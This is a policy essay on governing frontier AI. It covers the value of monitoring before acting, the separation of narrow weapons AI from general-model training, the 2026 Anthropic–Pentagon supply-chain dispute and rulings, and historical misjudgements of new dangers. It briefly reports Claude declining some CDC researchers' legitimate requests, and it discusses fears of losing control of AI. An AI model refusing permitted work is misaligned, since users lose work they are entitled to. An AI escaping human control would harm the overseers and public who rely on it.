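An official who counts only the benefits to their own country within one term would pay to prevent a disaster only if it were at least as likely as not. International agreements could partly correct this by sharing the cost among the countries that benefit.

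The calculation also assumes that the government must decide now or never. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 0.5 per cent or 10 per cent. If the government acts at once, it loses $40 billion on average in the first case and gains $150 billion in the second, for an overall average gain of $55 billion. If it instead spends $1 billion on monitoring, learns which probability is correct, and acts only if it is 10 per cent, its average gain rises to $74 billion.

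Winter and Bullock see this advantage in preparing first, but it disappears if the answer comes too late to use. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance of learning too late is below about 25 per cent. Two officials who agree on every other figure could still disagree about whether to wait if one thinks general AI is closer. In either case, monitoring is worth paying for if it helps officials act sooner or stop a precaution that proves unnecessary.

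### Measures both sides could accept

The two sides agree most readily on measures that produce information or strengthen defences, and incident reporting does both. In July, Hugging Face knew of a break-in and reported it to the police, while OpenAI had the records that explained who was responsible. A duty to report such events quickly to one office would have connected the break-in with those records sooner. Reporting would give people worried about loss of control early signs of it, and would give those who doubt the danger the evidence they say is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are among the doubters, already want governments to make reducing uncertainty a priority.

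Cyber defence is another likely area of agreement. If a government or a software maker can use a new model before the public does, it can find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Fist and Khan mention Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for this, and a US government programme that gives early access for 30 days. Kapoor and Narayanan think voluntary testing before release is a mild intervention that could help defenders in the same way. They object more to lasting limits on who may have a model.

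Resilience is less promising in biology. Fist and Khan think attackers may keep an advantage there because vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to produce than software patches. Someone could therefore consistently prefer resilience in cybersecurity and support stricter limits on models that help people design pathogens.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a set of international research priorities published in July, lists assessing the risk of losing control of AI, monitoring AI in use, and responding to incidents. Researchers can work on all three without agreeing on whether distant or present dangers are greater.

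| Measure | Main stage affected | Likely view of those who would act before proof | Likely view of those who favour resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | All | Support, for early warning | Support, for better evidence |
| Cyber defence | Use | Support, but think it insufficient | Support as a main policy |
| Government experts and testing | Before release | Support, to prepare for stronger rules | Support if it stays modest |
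| Protection for whistleblowers | Training and release | Support | Support |
| Lasting limits on release | Release | Support above a dangerous capability | Mostly oppose |
| Limits on training | Training | Many support, now or after a trigger | Oppose |

Agreement does not guarantee that governments will act. Kapoor and Narayanan blame a slow federal government for the lack of investment in resilience, and note that officials find it easier to justify rules for a few AI companies than for society as a whole. Repairing hospital computers and old water systems takes many budgets and many years, far longer than announcing a restriction on one company.

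### Where they part

The two sides disagree most about limits on training, because they differ on how and when a model becomes dangerous. A government can wait until release and help potential victims defend themselves if harm comes mainly from people who misuse a model. But defences timed to the public release come too late if a model can cause serious harm while its developer is still training or testing it. The summer's break-ins show that harm before release is possible, though so far on a scale that ordinary security teams could handle.

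They also disagree about whether society could recover. Resilience depends on people surviving a failure, learning from it and repairing the damage. People have done so with every technology so far, including some very dangerous ones. Those who fear superintelligence think it could be the first exception, and experience with milder failures cannot rule that out.

A capability trigger, a rule that takes effect after a model has shown a dangerous capability, might allow a partial compromise. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own standard, it would be less extraordinary than a rule based on argument alone. If Congress passed it in the ordinary way, it would also avoid their objection to emergency powers. But it would still restrict a developer for what others might do, or for what its model might do later. A sceptic could also fear that officials would lower the threshold once the rule was in place.

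Fist and Khan try to reduce the drawbacks of such a limit by directing it at research that uses AI to build better AI, and moving the freed staff and computing power into medicine, safety research and other applications. They also want the United States to extend its lead over other countries to give it more time to manage the risks. Extending that lead may be difficult while slowing down at home. It could also encourage rivals to speed up, which would leave less extra time than planned.

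## Whether guided missiles and other narrow military AI can be kept while general AI is slowed

A limit on training general AI would meet less resistance from the armed forces if it let them keep the weapons they already have. Narrow AI has guided missiles to their targets for decades, and defence ministers are unlikely to give those missiles up to slow the development of general AI. They may not have to, because guiding a missile and training a frontier model are such different tasks that a government could restrict the training without restricting the missiles. This argument holds up well for the weapons but less well for the headquarters that choose the targets, because American forces have used general models in their operations since 2024.

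### What guidance software does

Guidance software works out where the weapon is, recognises the target and steers towards it. The American Tomahawk cruise missile, which entered service in the 1980s, shows how simple such software can be. Over the sea, an early Tomahawk estimated its position from instruments that sensed its movements, and small errors built up as it flew. Once it reached land, a radar altimeter measured the height of the ground below, and the computer searched a stored map for the strip that best matched those heights.

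Suppose the altimeter measures 120, 150 and 140 metres at three successive points. One strip of the map has heights of 118, 152 and 141 metres, which differ from the measurements by less than 2 metres on average. Another has heights of 140, 150 and 120 metres, which differ by more than 13 metres on average. The computer places the missile over the first strip and corrects its course. A real missile compares many more points. Near the target, a camera photographs the ground and the computer matches the picture to stored images in much the same way. Later versions added satellite navigation.

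Planners can choose a building as a target before launch, but a ship moves, and a missile fired from far away may have to search for it. An anti-ship version of the Tomahawk could fly to an area and use its own radar to look for Soviet warships, with nobody directing it. It could have hit the wrong ship, and the US Navy withdrew it in the 1990s. A newer American missile, the LRASM, compares what its sensors detect with stored descriptions of ships. Its designers intended it to pick out one vessel in a group even when jamming has cut it off from satellites and from the crew that fired it.

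Some drones also find their own targets. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. In Ukraine, an operator often picks a target on a screen, and software steers the drone to it over the last few hundred metres after jamming breaks the radio link. All of these systems use narrow AI, although they differ in how much they do without an operator.

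### How much computing a weapon needs

A missile's computer has to be small and run on little power. Suppose a drone carries a module that can do 10^14 operations per second, roughly the speed of a good commercial one. It would do about 4 × 10^17 operations in an hour's flight, and would need about 32,000 years to reach 10^26, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

Engineers also have to train the program that recognises targets, which they do in a data centre before anyone builds the weapon. The table compares the three tasks. The figures for the drone and the recognition program are rough, but the conclusion would change only if they were wrong by a factor of many thousands.

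| Task | Operations | Share of the 2023 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One hour's flight on a drone's computer | 4 × 10^17 | 1 in 250 million |
| Training an ordinary image-recognition program | 10^19 | 1 in 10 million |
| Training a model at the threshold | 10^26 | All of it |

A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would therefore not affect existing missiles. Arms makers could also keep designing new ones, since even a recognition program that took a thousand times as many training operations as the one in the table would be far below the limit.

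The ban would also let armed forces keep the general models they already use. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a deployed copy of Anthropic's model Claude does not change by itself. Anthropic has to train a replacement to improve it, so a freeze on training would keep armed forces from getting the better models they expect.

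The gap in computing power between narrow and general AI may shrink. If developers learn to train general models with much less computing power, a government would have to lower the threshold, and the lower threshold might eventually affect large military projects too. That is still a long way off, because the gap is a factor of 10 million.

### What narrow and general AI share

Weapons and frontier models depend on some of the same resources, most clearly chips, so limits on those resources are less precise than a limit on training. A missile can use modest, long-proven processors, but armies also analyse satellite images and train drone software in simulation, which takes the kind of data-centre chips that frontier developers buy. A rule that rationed all such chips would affect military projects unless it exempted them. An exemption would need policing, because a defence ministry could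 train a general model on chips it had claimed for drones.

The overlap in staff is smaller, because people who design missile controls have different skills from those who train language models, although both industries want experts in image recognition. If frontier training slowed, some researchers might move to defence companies, and weapons that use narrow AI could improve faster.

Research on general AI is harder to separate from research on narrow military AI. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from work on machine translation published in 2017, and engineers now also use it to recognise images. A slowdown in general AI would deprive weapons designers of some future ideas, but they would keep what they already know.

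The most serious problem is now that weapons suppliers use general AI. For most of the missile age, the companies that built weapons had little to do with those that built general-purpose software. Now, as Judge Rita Lin found in the California case, defence contractors sell the US government products that include Claude or were made with its help. A general model may therefore have written part of the code in a narrow weapon. The weapon would still work if the training of general models stopped, but its maker would have to wait longer for a better programming tool.

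### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The US defence department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The directive covers the approval and use of weapons, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Harpy meets this definition, but a Tomahawk flying to a building doesn't, however sophisticated its navigation, because planners have chosen the target.

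The directive allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot, but the weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Designers must test them realistically, and senior officials must review most new kinds before development and again before use. Some kinds are exempt from review, such as operator-supervised defences that protect ships or bases from sudden mass attacks.

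The directive does not limit the training of frontier models. It is also departmental policy, not law, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. Anthropic's dispute with the department began partly because the law alone leaves so much open.

### How Claude came into military use

The department founded Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts with the large amount of video from drones. At first it used narrow AI programs that marked vehicles or buildings in a picture. Google worked on the project but decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and choose targets.

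Claude reached the armed forces mostly through partners such as Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, both of which Anthropic had teamed up with by November 2024. The Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. The department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

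Unlike a missile's software, a general model can read reports in several languages, summarise them, answer an officer's questions and draft a plan. Civilian customers pay for the same abilities, which improve with each new frontier model. A limit on training these models would therefore deprive a headquarters of improvements without affecting a missile battery.

In February 2026 Axios reported that American forces had used Claude in the intervention in Venezuela in which they captured President Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that they used Anthropic's models again in the war with Iran, even after the company's talks with the department had collapsed. Court filings in June showed that another general model, a government version of Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, had run inside Maven during operations against Iran. Cameron Stanley,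 the department's chief digital and AI officer, said the system had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours.

That is one target roughly every three minutes. Many officers work at once, so each may have had far longer to decide. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military says that people make the final decision. But at this pace, how well they decide depends heavily on what the software shows them.

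### The two limits

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its new platform for general models. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare in which the model would act without human control. Its terms for the department had already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, which the company restricts for ordinary customers.

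Anthropic had different reasons for the two refusals. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. An agency could stay within the law and still learn far more about citizens than lawmakers intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. A better model could remove the objection about weapons, but it would strengthen the one about surveillance.

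The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore mainly about who sets the limits on military use. The department would not let a supplier restrict lawful military operations, but Anthropic did not want to rely on the word "lawful" because the main rule on autonomous weapons is a policy that the department can change.

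The limits were also only contractual. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used its model. Amnesty International called a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people. Amodei said in June that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been involved in the strike, but that such a use would not have broken either limit. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of AI to kill without human control, but did not cover terrible decisions that people made with its help.

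### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth met Amodei. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

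These threats imply opposite judgements of Claude, because a designation treats a product as too dangerous to use, while the Defense Production Act is for goods the country cannot do without. Neither threat would have slowed the training of Claude's successor.

Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that needed to phase it out six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours, shortly before the war with Iran began.

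The formal decision came on 3 March and was based on a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during combat, and that its "hostile" statements to the press had increased the risk. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had made the remark to a software supplier, and Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

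On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the department's chief information officer told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

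The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They noted in their order that the armed forces had begun using Claude in various operations in 2024 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Department of War gets vital AI in wartime (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

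At the hearing in May, two of the judges treated unpredictability as a possible risk in itself. Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wants, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas, who wrote the opinion, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

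The courts reached different results partly because the laws define the risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad intent needed | Yes | No, according to the majority |
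| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful, permanent ban on enforcing it | Designation stands |

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that the second law also requires malicious intent and that nobody had shown any, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth had acted. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the majority in Washington thought he had acted because the contract talks failed.

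The dispute was about use, but the majority's reasoning also affects training. The judges accepted that Anthropic could not alter Claude after delivery, but held that its training could still constrain military operations. They cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had declined some researchers' requests. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic later fixed the problem. If a model's trained refusals can make it a security risk, developers that want defence work have a reason to train models that refuse less.

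The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling could reach well beyond AI, and asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills would now count as a supply-chain risk. On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, had criticised Lin's decision in August on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but that armed forces that depend on a supplier cannot accept uncertainty about whether it will restrict lawful operations.

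### What happened after the rulings

In September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven. Michael gave a more guarded answer on 20 November, when CNBC asked whether the department used Claude at all. He said it did not use Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are broader than the two in the court record.

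Other agencies had meanwhile been trying out Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and news reports that month said the NSA and NASA were deploying it. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. In May, Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. Lin wrote that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work this closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

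Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, claiming that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

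### How committed the armed forces are

The department still had access to other general models when it replaced Claude. GenAI.mil already offered Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, and in May 2026 the department reached agreements with other AI suppliers. Removing Claude took about seven months, during which the country fought a war. The armed forces evidently depend on having a frontier model, but not on any one company's. They can therefore accept a restriction on one developer far more easily than a limit on all developers.

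The department's plans for fiscal 2027 include requests for drones and government AI infrastructure, and it also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. Drones can mostly run on narrow AI, so a limit on frontier training would affect them little. It could affect data centres more, because the government could use them to train a general model of its own, as well as to analyse intelligence or run commercial models. The new command would give autonomous weapons a permanent staff and budget, and officers whose careers depend on them. Those officers would have little reason to oppose a limit on frontier training if it exempted their weapons, but they might fear that the exemption would not last.

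The department's contracts give it little direct influence over training. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, while the company has reportedly promised to spend an average of about $52 billion a year on computing. Losing the contract therefore couldn't have slowed Claude's development much. The indirect losses were larger. Anthropic says being designated a supply-chain risk cost it billions of dollars in business, presumably because some defence contractors stopped using Claude even for work unrelated to defence. But investors put $81 billion into the company in November, the day before Michael repeated that it was a supply-chain risk.

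### Resisting limits or demanding control

Armed forces that depend on general models could oppose any limit on training. An army that plans its operations with this year's model will want next year's, particularly if it expects an enemy to have something similar. Events in 2026 mostly fit this expectation. Hegseth considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, and his January strategy calls for the newest models within 30 days of release. Neither he nor Trump suggested during the dispute that frontier developers should slow down.

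Dependence could also make armed forces insist on systems they can trust. A commander who relies on a model has more to lose from its failures than someone who uses it to write emails. Michael's memo described models as vulnerable to manipulation and prone to hidden biases, and people who worry about losing control of AI have similar complaints. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. In principle, the armed forces could become powerful customers for better testing and research into how models make decisions.

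But the department and Anthropic meant different things by reliability. The department wanted a model that would never refuse a lawful order, while Anthropic was worried about a model that carries out an order and kills the wrong people. A model could be reliable in one sense but not the other, so training away the refusals would satisfy the department without making the model any better at identifying targets.

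The government's response also suggests that it prioritizes obedience. In the California case, it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, yet the department looked for replacements from suppliers that would accept its terms. If unpredictability were its main objection, the department would have had reason to keep all such models out of combat until developers understood them better.

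That could change after a serious failure. If a general model gave a headquarters false intelligence and American troops died because of it, officers would have reason to demand better evidence of reliability and the standing to get it. They would probably start by restricting the model's use, as they ground an aircraft after a crash. They would have reason to support a limit on training only if they concluded that newer models were becoming harder to control and that waiting for the next one would make the problem worse.

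A limit on training general AI would have the best chance of military support if it clearly exempted narrow weapons and let armed forces keep the general models they already have. They would then lose only future improvements, but they would still consider that a serious loss if their enemies kept improving their own models.

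## Whether officials recognise new dangers in time

Whether officers would ever conclude that newer models are becoming too dangerous to train depends on how well officials judge dangers that nobody has experienced. Governments have had to judge such dangers before. They acted on the possibility of an atomic bomb before anyone knew that one would work, armed against Soviet missiles that mostly did not exist, and ran short of masks in a pandemic despite having rehearsed for one. Three well-known cases can't show how often officials judge correctly, but their dates show where officials lost time.

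### The atomic bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within weeks physicists in several countries saw that a chain reaction might release enormous energy. Early in 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to slow the research by asking colleagues abroad to stop publishing their measurements, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Szilard then turned to governments, with Albert Einstein's help.

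| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August 1939 | Einstein signs a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb may be possible |
| 11 October 1939 | The economist Alexander Sachs takes the letter to Roosevelt |
| 21 October 1939 | A new uranium committee meets and soon supports $6,000 of experiments |
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Birmingham, calculate that a small bomb could work |
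| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD committee reports that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 |
| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt approves a much larger research effort |
| 17 June 1942 | Roosevelt approves building the production plants |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves the full programme, at about $500 million |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first bomb |

The American government took almost three years from Einstein's letter to decide to build the plants. For most of that time the warning was vague. Einstein thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel by ship. Frisch and Peierls were more definite, calculating that about a kilogram of one type of uranium might be enough. Their estimate was far too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms, but it persuaded the British to investigate. The MAUD committee's report then gave a weight,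 a cost and a date, and Roosevelt acted within three months.

Even a specific warning can fail to reach the people who could act on it. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee, locked the British findings on the atomic bomb in his safe. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, discovered this when he visited in August 1941, and he lobbied American scientists until they took the findings to the White House.

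Roosevelt and Churchill acted on a speculative threat, since nobody had yet produced a chain reaction when Roosevelt approved the plants. But as with Iraq in 2003, the threat came from an enemy. Germany was at war with Britain, its scientists had discovered fission, and it seemed likely to be working on a bomb. Frisch and Peierls recognised that the weapon would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. But they knew of no shelter against it, and concluded that the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with a British one.

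The United States started its atomic bomb project for fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and continued it after learning that Germany was nowhere near one. American investigators found papers showing this in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The United States did not propose international control of atomic energy until June 1946, after it had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. A government that began a national AI project because it feared a rival might find it just as hard to stop on learning that the rival was far behind.

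### The missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket able to do that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American analysts had to estimate how many such missiles the Soviet Union would soon have, but they had very few photographs to work from.

| Date of American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes ready some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
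| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

Historians usually put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles deployed in 1961 at four. US analysts had overestimated it mainly because they treated what Soviet factories could build as a guide to what Soviet leaders would order. The first model was cumbersome and took many hours to prepare, so the leaders chose to build very few and wait for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which stood to gain missiles and bombers of its own, tended to give higher estimates than the Army and Navy.

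President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but he could not discuss some of his evidence in public because it came from secret flights over Soviet territory. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election and won. Satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 they had largely settled the question, almost four years after it arose.

The correction came too late to change policy much. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the administration still expanded the American missile force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to offset America's actual lead.

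An analyst who judges a Chinese AI programme by its chips could repeat the missile gap error of 1958. The analyst could estimate from the chips how large a model China could train if its leaders devoted them all to one project, but not whether the leaders intend to do so. Satellite images can't reveal a training run's purpose, so this kind of mistake might last longer than the earlier one.

### Pandemic planning before 2020

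Pandemics should be easier to foresee, because they have happened before. Influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and a deadly bird flu infected people in Hong Kong in 1997. In November 2005 President George W. Bush published a national strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. Congress granted most of it, and the government stockpiled masks and medicines.

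The preparations then decayed. During the mild flu pandemic of 2009 the government handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from its stockpile and never replaced most of them. In 2016 White House staff wrote a 69-page guide to the decisions a new outbreak would require. Two years later the Trump administration broke up the White House office for global health security and moved its work to other teams.

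Officials also practised for pandemics. In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, in which ministers and local services responded to a simulated severe flu pandemic. The government concluded that the country was not ready for a real one. The public inquiry into Covid later found that the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations by June 2020. American officials ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. In its scenario, a flu virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. The participants argued over which agency was in charge and discovered that the country could not quickly make enough masks.

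China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia to the World Health Organization on 31 December 2019. Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020. More than fourteen years after Bush's pandemic strategy, the American stockpile held about 12 million usable high-grade masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year.

Officials had an example of what they risked by acting early. In 1976, after a new swine flu killed a soldier at an army base in New Jersey, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people had been vaccinated when the government stopped the programme in December. The pandemic never came, some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. No official faced comparable consequences for letting the mask stockpile run down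 after 2009.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper by Generous, Cook and Pruet, draws on dozens of conversations with American security leaders. It describes a "deep reluctance" to spend scarce money on protection against threats that may never materialise. The three also think planners will misjudge AI if they assume that science will keep advancing at its past pace. Accuracy at predicting the shapes of the hardest proteins rose only from about 14 to 32 per cent between 1994 and 2016. At that rate it would not have reached the level of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. AlphaFold got there within a few years, less time than the roughly eleven years it takes to build a new American submarine.

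Planners who recognise the danger sooner would not necessarily favour a slowdown. Generous and colleagues believe that an AI outside human control could threaten the United States as seriously as a hostile state. They recommend a large effort to identify the threats AI can create, and closer partnerships to bring frontier models into defence work.

### Learning the odds from experience

Psychologists have an explanation for why a well-known danger can still seem remote. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of each gamble, with its odds. The others learned about the gambles by pressing two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each press showed one outcome drawn at random, and the students could press as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted.

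| Choice between | Rare outcome | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| An 80% chance of winning 4, or winning 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| A 10% chance of winning 32, or winning 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| A 2.5% chance of winning 32, or a 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

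Of the six problems that Hertwig and colleagues set, the choice between two losses is the most like a decision about a precaution. People could accept a small certain loss or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2. Most of those who had read the odds accepted the certain loss, but most of those who had learned them by sampling took the gamble. The researchers concluded that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average.

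Much of the difference comes from small samples. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times in total. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the large loss. In 2018 Dirk Wulff and colleagues pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and confirmed the pattern. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the difference remained even when people had seen enough outcomes to know the odds.

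An official's career is also a small sample. If a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, two in three officials will not see it in a twenty-year career. Officials who use AI models every day without harm are much like the students pressing buttons. An official who reads a vivid account of AI causing a catastrophe is more like the students who read the odds, and may overreact.

The comparison is loose because the odds behind the buttons never changed, while each new AI model may be more dangerous than the last. Even a long and careful sample of older models could therefore mislead officials. The students also knew that the odds they read were accurate, but nobody can give officials reliable odds for general AI.

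### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Officials also differ in what they treat as evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and their intelligence agencies judged an enemy's intentions. She studied how the British viewed Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations viewed the Soviet Union.

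Leaders relied on their own theories about the adversary and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings. Such impressions can mislead or inform. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain was disastrously wrong to believe, after his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938, that Hitler would keep his word. President Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly from November 1985 and rightly came to trust him, and by 1988 he no longer regarded the Soviet Union as an evil empire.

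Intelligence agencies paid more attention to military forces, which they had the staff and methods to count. In the late 1980s American analysts could see that the Soviet Union still had its huge arsenal, and they were slower than Reagan to accept that its aims had changed. Carter's advisers also disagreed about Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw it as evidence of expansionism, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought it was mostly opportunism.

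Yarhi-Milo studied hostile states, whose leaders officials can meet. An AI model has no leader, and the nearest substitute is the head of the company that made it. If her findings carry over, presidents and ministers will judge the danger partly by whether they trust that person, and agencies will judge it by things they can count, such as chips. Either group could miss a change in how models behave. In its memo on Anthropic, the US defence department treated the company's remarks to the press as adding to the risk. This fits the pattern in one respect, but a single dispute can't establish it.

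### What officials say in surveys

Most surveys of officials have reached people with little say over frontier models. The most detailed, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), covers 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

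This is some evidence that officials can change their minds before there is visible harm. ChatGPT had not caused a disaster, but it had shown a large audience what AI could do. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes, such as the wave of news coverage. The officials mostly wanted rules about how people use AI, such as stricter data privacy, which 80 per cent favoured. About half said they did not know enough to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought they probably wouldn't have to make any in the next few years.

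British members of parliament were no more confident at the time. In a YouGov poll, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44 per cent were optimistic about AI but only 23 per cent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Both surveys predate the models of 2026.

A more recent survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, reached people closer to defence. It asked 111 security experts, from former under secretaries to retired generals and admirals, about AI in areas such as intelligence, cybersecurity and nuclear weapons. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global leadership in AI.

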